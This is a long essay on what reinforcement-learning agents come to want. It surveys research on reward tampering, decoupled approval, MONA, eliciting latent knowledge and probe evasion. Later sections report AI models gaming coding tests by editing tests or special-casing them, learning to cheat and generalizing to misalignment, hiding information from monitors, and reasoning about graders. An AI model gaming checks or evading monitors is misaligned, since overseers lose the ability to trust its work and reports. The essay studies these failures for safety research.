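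In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that to want something for its own sake is literally to represent it as a reward. A creature does this if its representation of the thing helps to drive the reward signal that its brain learns from.

This theory is hard to apply to the workshop agent. Its reward arrives through the wire whether or not its world model contains a press at that moment, so a press behind a covered lens produces the same reward as any other. If only the world model can represent things, the agent's representation of a press plays no part in producing the reward, and the agent does not want the press in Schroeder's sense. We could instead treat the current as a sensory signal that represents presses. The agent then wants presses, and a shorted wire falsely signals one. But the current could equally well represent the circuit closing, in which case the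 signal from a short is accurate. Schroeder's theory therefore leads back to the distality problem, this time about what the reward signal represents.

A third reading draws on temporal-difference learning. When the agent unexpectedly sees that a press is coming, its value estimate jumps, which produces a prediction error before any reward has arrived. If that error counts as the teaching signal, the agent's representation of a press helps to drive the signal, so the agent does want the press. This is closer to the view of Byrnes, who locates an agent's wants in its value function. However, anything with a learned value, including a mere step towards a reward, would then count as something the agent wants for its own sake.

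### Pointing a goal at the world

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, reached the distality problem from a different starting point. In "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2016), Jessica Taylor and three co-authors listed "environmental goals" among the field's open problems. They asked how to build a system that robustly pursues goals about the state of its environment when learning algorithms usually define success by the data a system receives. An agent with such a goal about the button would prefer a press to footage of one. Hibbard's state-utility agent has this kind of goal, provided that somebody can identify the press in its model.

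Abram Demski's "Stable Pointers to Value" (2017) concerns goals that designers cannot write down and the agent has to learn from people. A fixed utility function removes the motive for tampering, but if people's feedback determines what the agent counts as good, the agent may gain by changing the feedback. Demski wanted a pointer to people's values that would keep referring to those values while the agent was still learning them. The drugged person illustrates the difficulty. If the designers define a press as an act of approval, an agent whose standard is whatever the person now approves of can count the drugged press as a success, but an agent that treats approval as evidence about what the person wanted beforehand would not.

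Wentworth's pointers problem applies to the designers too, because their own concept of a press is part of a model. To give the agent the right goal, they would have to find the variable in its model that corresponds to one in theirs, and the two models may divide things up differently. The designers' own variable may also be imprecise. For example, whether tapping a touchscreen counts as pressing the button depends on why the question matters. The designers know why it matters to them, since they used the press to tell the agent that it had done well, but the agent has only the presses to go on.

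### When the picture of the world changes

A concept that works today can fail when the agent learns more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. A goal about sensory inputs would avoid this problem, because the set of possible inputs never changes. De Blanc finds such a goal unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the environment, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for them. Taylor and her co-authors later gave the same reason.

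He suggests translating the goal. The agent looks for a map φ that gives, for each state *y* of the new model, a probability for each state *x* of the old one, and then averages the old utilities:

```
U_new(y)  =  Σ  φ(x | y) · U_old(x)
```

A second map runs from the old model to the new. The agent chooses both maps to make the two models' predictions about sensations and the effects of actions match as closely as possible, without using the names of the states.

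De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. The best result matched the new ends to the old ones and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old inner positions. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, which is what most people would expect.

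The touchscreen is similar. In the old model, finished work led to the state "button down", and reward followed. In the new model, finished work leads to "screen tapped", and reward follows, so the map would probably match the tap to the press. But if the agent senses its reward, a shorted wire also resembles "button down" because reward follows it, though it resembles "button up" because the button on the wall doesn't move. A map that put even a tenth of the short's probability on "button down" would give the short a tenth of a press's value, so a rapid series of shorts could outweigh an occasional press.

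The formula also cannot add distinctions that the old model lacked. If a willing press and a drugged press both map entirely to "button down", they get the same utility, even if the new model clearly separates them. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He hoped it would prompt others to work on the problem, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

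### Concepts that different minds share

So far, the agent could have drawn the boundary of "press" almost anywhere. Wentworth expects fewer possibilities because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he explains in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Under this hypothesis, many kinds of mind that develop under selection pressure in our world would arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. These would mostly be the concepts that people already use, and they would mostly summarize the information about a thing that still matters far away from it.

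Some mathematics supports the last part. If things directly affect only their neighbours, information has to pass through many steps to get far. According to Wentworth's telephone theorem, in the limit of long distances, noise wipes out all information except what is passed along almost perfectly. A button press leaves traces in the camera footage, the person's memory and the agent's later behaviour, while the position of each speck of dust on the button soon makes no difference to anything. A learner trying to predict or influence distant events therefore has good reason to track the press and ignore the dust.

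Learning seems to require some such preference among concepts. There are 2ⁿ possible images of *n* bits, and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways of sorting them into "apple" and "not apple". A learner that treated every sorting as equally likely would need about 2ⁿ labelled images, yet a baby learns the word from one or two apples. The hypothesis could explain this, since the baby would already have a concept of an apple and only need to attach the word. Similarly, an agent that learned about buttons before its first reward could attach value to a concept it already had. It would probably not consider "a press or a sneeze", although that fits its training just as well.

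The evidence is suggestive but limited. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned that neural networks can memorize random images with random labels but take longer to learn them than real pictures, which might mean that unnatural categories are harder to learn. But he also mentioned that programs that learn by playing only with copies of themselves invent arbitrary codes that outsiders can't follow. Wentworth accepted that optimal behaviour alone doesn't guarantee natural concepts, since a system could scramble its internal representations and unscramble them before producing its output. He expects natural concepts to come from pressure towards strategies that still work when conditions change slightly. His theorems did not yet cover which agents would share concepts.

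Later work has compared trained networks directly. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues used pictures and their captions to check whether vision models and language models treat the same things as similar. Agreement rose as the language models improved, but it reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether that counts as strong. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the internal codes of different text models without any matched examples, which requires the codes to share some structure. But those models learned from similar human writing, so they may agree because of what they read rather than how the world is. Neither study involved an agent that learns from reward, or shows which of its concepts such an agent would come to value.

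If the hypothesis is right, it helps designers mainly against strange alternatives. It would also make the concept of a press easier to find inside the agent, if designers can read its internals. It helps much less in distinguishing the press from the image or the current, because those are natural concepts too. People have long had a word for a film of something, and engineers depend on the idea of a closed circuit.

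Two of the interview's examples show why the current would qualify. When a gear turns in a gearbox, information about its speed is spread throughout the gear but doesn't reach somebody standing outside. A house with two directional antennas could broadcast *The Simpsons* one way and the residents' heart rates the other, which would produce different natural concepts in each direction. Like the house, the button sends out two different signals, light to the camera and current down the wire, and the same pulse is present along the wire's whole length. An agent that already uses buttons in its own projects, as Byrnes imagines, would have a concept of that pulse before its first reward.

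## Why the right target is hard to engineer

Designers who want an agent to value the press, or better still the finished job, have to arrange its training to favour that target. They can choose when the agent learns, what it sees, how it scores its plans and which of its actions they grade.

### When to stop the learning

Designers can freeze the agent's value function or let it keep changing as long as the agent runs. In the delta-rule example, unrewarded recordings took value away from the image, and rewarded shorts then took value away from the press, so the best time to freeze it would be after the recordings and before the shorts.

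On this choice, Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) distinguishes learning facts from acquiring new wants. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala teaches someone a fact without changing what they want, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it makes them want to do it again. A capable agent has to keep learning facts, but designers could stop it from acquiring new wants, and Byrnes thinks it could still be very capable.

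As long as the agent's wants keep changing, they fit the reward function more and more closely, including the parts the designers got wrong. Once they stop changing, any mistakes in them remain, so the agent might go on enjoying recordings, or have no interest in a touchscreen that replaced the button. Byrnes therefore attributes specification gaming to updates that make an agent's wants worse, and goal misgeneralization to a failure to update them.

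A standard remedy for overfitting in machine learning is to stop training early. This works if the model learns the intended pattern before it starts to fit the noise. Byrnes doubts that an agent's desires develop in this order. Suppose a designer punishes an agent for misleading people. "Don't be misleading" is no simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", because both require the agent to model what the other person believes. Byrnes expects the agent to learn the second rule first, because the punishment comes when the person notices and gets annoyed. In that case even the first update goes in the wrong direction, so stopping early doesn't help. The button is an easier case, because the agent comes to value the press well before anyone shorts the wire.

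Designers could also stop the learning selectively, for example by letting the value function of the agent in the workshop change only while a person is standing at the button. If a screwdriver slipped in an empty room and shorted the wire, the agent would receive the current but learn nothing from it. Byrnes thinks human compassion depends partly on an arrangement like this. But the workshop would need a device that detects people, and whenever that device was wrong, the agent could learn a false lesson or miss a true one.

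An agent that understands its own training may protect its wants without any help from the designers, as Byrnes protects his by never smoking. His other example is a man partway through a long disarmament project who turns down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. Byrnes considers this kind of self-protection a strong tendency but not an inevitable one, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older. If an agent does fix its wants, the result depends on what it happened to learn first, and perhaps even on the random numbers used in training. Designers can study a reward function and ask which strategies would score well on it, but this is much less useful for predicting what an agent will want if it fixed its wants partway through training.

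Byrnes considers this unpredictability minor compared with what happens to frozen wants when the agent's concepts change. If "human flourishing" has a high value, the agent has to decide whether an unfamiliar situation counts as flourishing. A person in doubt can imagine the situation from several angles and notice how they feel about it. The agent has no such reactions, so it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that have no value yet. Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". They judge whether something is flourishing by consulting their own moral reactions, so the concept seems to extend to new cases by itself.

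A commenter replied that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions learned from human text and later training. Byrnes thinks such cases are more familiar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

One way around the problem would be to choose a target so precise that no discovery could make it ambiguous. Byrnes knows of no concept that would stay precise in every possible future, be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and also help protect society from other dangerous agents. The button press is fairly close to precise, but it isn't safe for a powerful agent to pursue.

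### Hiding the button

Byrnes would make an agent want button presses by showing it every press. Designers who want it to value the work could hide the presses instead. In Byrnes's version, the agent writes an email and presses "send". The programmers sometimes pause the agent then, read the email and choose a score, then restart the agent and deliver the reward immediately. The agent never sees a hand move towards a button or a disapproving face. Sending a good email feels satisfying to the agent, much as swallowing food does to a hungry person.

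Hiding the button rules out the press and its image as targets, because the agent experiences neither. It does not rule out the reward itself, because an agent that knows about computers can still think about reward. Hiding the button also removes the only visible event common to all the agent's jobs. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training makes reasoning about reward dominant even if it was improbable at the start.

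A more ordinary rival target is the appearance of a finished job. Suppose the programmers grade 100 jobs, of which 85 are finished and look finished, 10 only look finished, and 5 are finished but look unfinished. The programmers reward the 95 that look finished, which include only 85 of the 90 finished jobs. If the agent can tell being finished from looking finished, a value function that fits these rewards will put all its value on the appearance.

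Byrnes's main objection to hiding the button is that he expects the agent to value seeming to complete the task, and to dislike getting caught misbehaving rather than misbehaviour itself. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he extends the objection to almost every reward function in the research literature, arguing that they will eventually produce AI that pretends to be cooperative while looking for chances to do serious harm. If the button is hidden, he expects the agent to want a copy of itself on the internet, where it could gain power.

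A commenter replied with the argument from Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent would protect the values it formed before discovering the reward mechanism. But the commenter added that punishing students for cheating might teach them that cheating is wrong, or might just teach them to wait until the teacher leaves the room.

Byrnes illustrates both sides with two stories. In the first, somebody has secretly put a device in your brain that rewards you whenever you look at wispy clouds, so you come to like looking at them. You don't immediately stop liking clouds when you find out about the device, which suggests that a value can survive the discovery of its cause. In the second, a smoker learns of an electronic cigarette that is cheaper, healthier and just as satisfying in every way, and agrees to switch permanently. This suggests that a value may give way as soon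 as a better source of the same satisfaction is available.

Turner's reply works better against the wire than against the appearance of finished work. The agent can avoid learning to value the current by leaving the wall alone, but it will encounter careless grading in its normal work. Suppose it starts by valuing only real completion, with a learning rate of 0.2. Rewarding a job that only looks finished then has the same effect as an accidental short. After seven such rewards, each followed by plenty of jobs that really are finished, the agent values the appearance more than the completion. If the programmers wrongly reward one job in 20, this takes about 140 jobs.

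An agent that cared about completion could prevent the drift by repairing or reporting every fault it noticed. But the lapses may be too small to catch. Byrnes imagines an agent that earns reward for saying what it believes, then for saying what it 95% believes, then 90%. Each step brings the same reward, so the agent learns that sincerity makes no difference to its reward.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

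Current-RF optimization takes away the agent's motive to change its reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses it with a causal diagram. Arrows run from the agent's action to the next state of the world and to the reward function that will be in force by then. Both have arrows to the next reward. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to what the agent is maximizing. For an ordinary agent, the reward function lies on such a path, so the agent may gain by changing it.

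The remedy is a small change in what the agent adds up. Let *S* be the state of the world at a later step *t*, Θ the reward function in force, and *k* the present step.

```
ordinary agent             Σ  R(S_t ; Θ_t)
present-function agent     Σ  R(S_t ; Θ_k)
```

Replacing the reward function would not directly raise the present-function agent's score, but it could affect that score indirectly. A new function would change the agent's later actions, and so the states that its present function scores. An agent that takes this into account will try to preserve its present function, even if the function is wrong and the designers want to correct it. Everitt and his colleagues remove this incentive with an agent that plans as though it will keep its present function throughout.

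A small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area illustrates the difference. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can correct this mistake by walking over the user's square, or change the rewards directly by walking over certain other squares.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
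| Present-function agent that foresees changes to its function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Present-function agent that ignores such changes | Neither avoids the user nor alters the payments, and collects diamonds |
| Agent that treats the user's correction as evidence of the right function | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

Each success depends on assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for instance, other people read the reward function and become convinced that the agent will cooperate. The agent that learns from the user needs a correct account of how the user's behaviour reflects the intended goal. It may also value learning that goal enough to interrogate the user by force.

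Suppose the designers in the workshop write a reward program that examines the camera picture and returns 1 if the button is down. Like the observation-utility agent, this agent has no motive to rewrite the program or short the wire, but it has a motive to show the camera a false picture. In another version of the grid, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its view of four squares. It gets the most reward by filling all four and going to the goal area.

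The agent needs to see where it is going, so it has some reason not to spoil its own view. If the designers give the reward program a separate camera, perhaps for security, the agent can tamper with that camera and still see, so it has more reason to tamper.

### Grading actions the agent did not take

Another approach is to stop an action from affecting its own grade. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have a person judge how good an action would be overall, including its later effects. The agent tries to maximize this approval at each step without adding up future scores. At every step it draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the person about the other. It learns only from the person's answer.

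Suppose the agent can either tidy the workshop, which the person rates at 1, or interfere with the feedback, which the person rates at 0. Interfering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the agent gets ratings only for what it does, tidying brings 1 and interfering brings 10. Now let it ask about a separately chosen action, and let *p* be the probability that it interferes:

```
average rating when it asks about tidying      =  1 + 10p
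average rating when it asks about interfering  =  0 + 10p
```

Interference inflates both ratings equally, so the rating for tidying stays higher by 1 no matter how often the agent interferes. Uesato and colleagues prove a general version of this for two learning algorithms, assuming the corruption adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the agent asks about.

Uesato and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might improve its own ratings specifically. If the agent persuaded the person that interfering was wonderful, it would get the bonus only when it asked about interfering. The average rating for interfering would still be 10*p*, but tidying would get only 1, so interfering would rate higher once *p* exceeded 0.1. They suspect that the method still works if the agent rarely chooses such actions, which fits this arithmetic, but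 they leave the proof to later work.

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had built it because ordinary simulations deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. In REALab, the feedback is a number represented by the distance between two blocks, so an agent that moves the blocks changes the feedback it receives. The simulation separately records the true reward, which the designers use only to evaluate the agent.

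In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Each approval method appears twice below, once with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and once with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

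| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

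The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly how often agents disturb them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients did no worse. The agents that received approval for the action they had just taken had no reason to seek out the blocks, and interfered only when they came across them on the way to the apples.

Uesato and colleagues first tested the detector on an ordinary agent that had not trained against it, and it caught every episode with tampering. They then trained an agent against the detector, ending an episode whenever it fired and subtracting more reward the more strongly it indicated tampering. This agent found a less conspicuous way to disturb the blocks, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

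These results are averages over two training runs for most of the methods, and the approval was unusually good because it came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A real person would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, and might well approve of a plan that only sounds good. Decoupling prevents the agent from gaining by corrupting a grade, but it doesn't correct a grade that was already wrong.

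### Looking only one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a similar restriction on planning but give feedback on the actions that the agent takes. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent learns only from the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

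```
ordinary agent    r_now + γ · r_next + γ² · r_after + ...
MONA agent        r_now + approval_now
```

In the workshop chain, this is like setting the discount γ to 0. Value would no longer spread back from the wire signal, and a finished job would gain value only if the person approved of it directly.

Farquhar and colleagues address strategies that take several steps, where an early action earns little but makes a later reward easier to get. In one of their three experiments, an agent moves blocks around a grid while a camera monitors it. The designers want it to score with one block. An ordinary agent learns to obstruct the camera's view and then score twice, but the MONA agent does not.

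Suppose each score is worth 1. Blocking the camera earns 0 immediately but leads to a total of 2, so an ordinary agent prefers it to acting honestly, which earns a total of 1. Suppose also that the overseer sees no use in blocking the camera and rates it 0, but rates moving a block towards the goal 0.5. The MONA agent compares 0 with 0.5 and moves the block, even if it knows what it could do with the camera blocked.

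The overseer must make this judgement without seeing how the action turned out. If approval were based on the scores that followed similar actions in the past, blocking the camera would get a rating of 2 and the problem would return. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed in experiments that approval based on outcomes can bring back such strategies. They also found that an overseer with imprecise foresight can still work well.

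In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so passing them was trivial. Across ten training runs per method, models trained this way earned high measured rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In a third experiment, on loan applications, an ordinary agent learned to hide references to an applicant's nationality from a monitor, and MONA prevented this too.

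Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has no incentive under its training objective to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for that action, for instance by making the overseer think the action will turn out well. The workshop agent could gain by describing a half-finished job as finished, if it could do so in one step. Training might still produce an agent that pursues other goals over many steps, because MONA only removes the incentive to learn such goals.

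The method also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues, writing in 2025, meant MONA for future systems whose strategies people might be unable to evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose dangers they considered limited.

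### More sensors, and what the system knows

An overseer can judge the work better with more evidence. In the workshop, the designers could add a microphone for the click and a sensor for vibrations in the wall, and give reward only if both agree with the camera. If each device wrongly reports a press one time in twenty, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in 8,000 cases. But that figure applies only to accidental errors, and an agent that gains from false reports has a reason to make all three devices wrong at the same time. Extra sensors make tampering harder, but the reward still depends on what the devices report rather than on the press itself.

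An agent that had deceived the sensors would presumably still know that nobody had pressed the button. Hibbard's proposal to score inferred states uses this knowledge, and Everitt and his co-authors develop it into a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as its input. Those beliefs are hard to read because different models can encode them differently. One model might represent 90% confidence in a press as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that suits the first model would reward the second for believing that the button had not been pressed. If the agent keeps learning, the way it encodes beliefs may also change.

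The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, made this its main problem in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The paper describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and leave the cameras showing a perfect picture of it. The designers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond using the AI's internal state, but they can train it only on cases where people know the right answer.

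Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the AI knows into an answer. The other works out what a person looking at the camera pictures would believe and gives that as the answer. They agree whenever the people are right, so the training data can't separate them, and they disagree when the people are wrong, which is when the designers need help. The report considered many ways to favour the translator, such as penalizing reporters that are complicated or slow, and described possible cases in which each method would fail. The reporter was supposed to solve the problem of the press and the image, but training it raises the same problem.

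Fabien Roger and colleagues tested part of the problem in "Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" (2023). They built four text datasets, each with an outcome and several measurements of whether it had occurred. A language model could predict the measurements accurately. The task was to distinguish, among cases where every measurement was positive, those where the outcome had occurred from those where the measurements had been tampered with. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

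Later work found that the true answer can often be read from a network's internal activity. In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read this internal activity. On questions harder than those used to train it, the best probe still recovered 75% of the difference in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, by a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught 95 to 99% of a model's deceptive responses while raising false alarms on 1% of unrelated conversations, but they judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

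Such results come from networks that nobody has optimized to fool the probe. In "Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses" (2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests while its internal activity looked harmless. These inputs often cut the share of harmful cases that a probe caught from 100% to 0%, while the model still complied about 90% of the time. In a more complex task, writing database queries, hiding the activity made the model perform worse. Bailey's team attacked the probes deliberately, but rewarding an agent based on a probe's output would create similar pressure to fool the probe during training, as when the REALab agent learned to get past its detector.

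### Every reward rests on a measurement

The probe is one more measuring device, like the button. A current in the wire measures whether somebody has pressed the button, and the press measures what that person thinks of the work. An approval score measures what an overseer expects from an action. A probe measures a pattern in a network that has usually accompanied a certain belief. In each case, the learning algorithm receives the reading and never the event itself. If a real press and an imitation produce the same reading *m*, they must produce the same reward:

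```
m(real press) = m(imitation)   →   reward(real press) = reward(imitation)
```

An imitation can produce the same instrument reading as the real event. Better instruments make this rarer, and designers can check one instrument against another, but the second also gives only a reading, which an imitation could match. Reward can therefore teach an agent to prefer the real event only where some instrument gives different readings for the two. Where none does, the preference has to come from concepts the agent already had, or from its never having been rewarded for the imitation.

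## What trained AI systems have come to pursue

Companies train language models extensively on coding tasks that a program can grade. In a typical task, the model gets a description of a function and writes the code for it. A grading program then runs tests on the code, and the training system records a score as the reward signal. The working program corresponds to the press, the passing tests to the image, and the recorded score to the wire signal.

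The match isn't exact. In the workshop, nothing that happens in the camera affects the wire, but the tests lie on the path from the program to the score:

```
working program → tests pass → score recorded → reward signal → model changes
```

A recording of a press therefore earns no reward, while a faked pass earns full reward. Suppose the delta rule assigns weights to three features: the working program, the passing tests and the score. If the model solves every task honestly, each gets 1/3. If it sometimes fakes a pass, the program's weight falls to 0 and the other two get 1/2 each. If it also finds a way to change the score while the tests fail, all the weight ends up on the score. Experience with fakes thus teaches the model to stop valuing the program, whereas in the workshop it taught the agent to value the press.

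### What a passed test leaves open

A model that passes sound tests with a correct program could be pursuing the program, the passed tests or the score. Only situations where it can achieve one without the others can show which it is pursuing.

| Situation | Model that wants a working program | Model that wants passing tests | Model that wants the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test contains a mistake, so a correct program fails it | writes the correct program | makes the test pass | makes the test pass |
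| The model can change the score without passing the tests | writes the correct program | makes the tests pass | changes the score |
| The tests will run, but nobody will record a score | writes the correct program | makes the tests pass | has no reason to do either |

The same ambiguity affected older and simpler systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent from 2022 that learned to run to the right through a level instead of collecting the coin that brought its reward.

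Language models complicate this because they also follow instructions. A model that makes an incorrect test pass may think the user wants it to. It may also disbelieve what the experimenters tell it. When Højmark and colleagues explicitly described a conflict between the grader and the user in the prompt, some models recognized that they were being tested and sided with the user because they expected the real graders to reward that.

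### Tests no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built the first situation in the table. They took coding tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software. They then had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In one problem, the correct count for the numbers from 10 to 20 is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In another version of each task, they kept the original test and added a second one that contradicted it. The instructions told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed a task had cheated.

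GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer, counted how often the test had called the function, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

Part of this cheating came from unclear instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, cheated more than 85% of the time under the loosest prompt, which was to write a function that followed the description and passed all the tests. No honest function could do both. Under the strictest prompt, which was to stop and explain any flawed test, cheating fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time under a third prompt,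 which was only to follow the description and didn't mention passing the tests. GPT-5's 54% cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks was also measured under the strict instructions.

Zhong and colleagues also let the models end a task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks then fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A model that pursued passing tests above everything else would have ignored the flag. The two OpenAI models seem to have done much of their cheating because they had no other acceptable way to finish. But a model that pursued the score might also have used the flag if it predicted that the designers would reward it for doing so.

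Nobody rewarded the models for passing these tests. Writing about reports that o3 lied and cheated for its users, Byrnes cautioned that such cheating is not by itself reward hacking, which he also calls specification gaming, because a model in ordinary use receives no reward from reinforcement learning. The model might have earned reward by cheating in training, which would have been reward hacking. But OpenAI might also have trained it on tasks where cheating was impossible, and this training might have made it ruthless about getting results, which then led it to cheat in use. Either history would produce the same behaviour on an impossible test, so identifying the cause requires evidence about training.

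### Teaching a model to cheat

A model can learn to cheat from a small share of its training examples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built a coding environment that checks separately whether the tests pass and whether the answer is mathematically correct. They trained models first to imitate worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The models learned to cheat even when as few as 1% of the examples contained cheating. The cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

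In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow five rules of good conduct, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They used invented documents about the rules, then example answers, then rewards from a judge that checked whether the model followed them. Afterwards they rewarded it in coding environments that allowed cheating. The same rewards raised cheating on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks from 3% to 38% in the original model, which had not been trained on the rules. The models that had learned the rules also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the rules did not reduce the cheating.

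Blocking could not protect the rule the models had learned first, "Don't game the evaluation", because that rule predicted the judge's rewards but not those of the coding environments, which left plenty of error to learn from. The models may also never have applied the rule to this kind of coding. Before they received any reward for cheating, the models trained on the rules already cheated on impossible SWE-bench tasks about as often as the original model. But on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it used words like "grateful", they still cheated less than the original model after the same training.

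A second experiment by Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. By the end, the models that had learned the rules answered about as often as the original model. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not cover the request, for instance because a shiv was only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the original model. The rule against harm evidently still figured in the models' reasoning after it had stopped controlling their behaviour.

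### Whether cheating spreads

Anthropic's "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL" (November 2025) suggests that models can learn something broader than wanting a score. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used invented documents together with coding environments from Anthropic's real training. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the result was strong and consistent misalignment beyond the reward hacking itself. A model that had learned only to want a score would have no reason to misbehave where no score was at stake.

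One explanation is that the model draws on human writing, in which people who cheat tend to do other bad things. If so, the effect should depend on how the model interprets the cheating. Højmark and colleagues report that prompts that make cheating acceptable during training can partly prevent the spread to other bad behaviour, even when the reward is unchanged. They also report that undesirable behaviour can still result.

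Documents with a similar message did not prevent misalignment in an experiment described in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). The experiment used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. The misalignment appeared even after the model was trained on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good character. The documents apparently didn't determine what the model learned from cheating.

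Learning to cheat does not always lead to broader misalignment. In the experiment that used only reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat in some settings and sometimes found new ways to cheat, but its behavior generalized very little beyond seeking success or reward where this was fairly easy. OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on a version of o3 and found no misaligned answers. But that version had rarely succeeded in cheating during training, so OpenAI's finding does not contradict Anthropic's result.

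### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI's reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act, and researchers can search it for references to scores and graders. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya did this for o3 in a March 2026 post for OpenAI, "Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight". Over a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training, reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. In one environment, it increased while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

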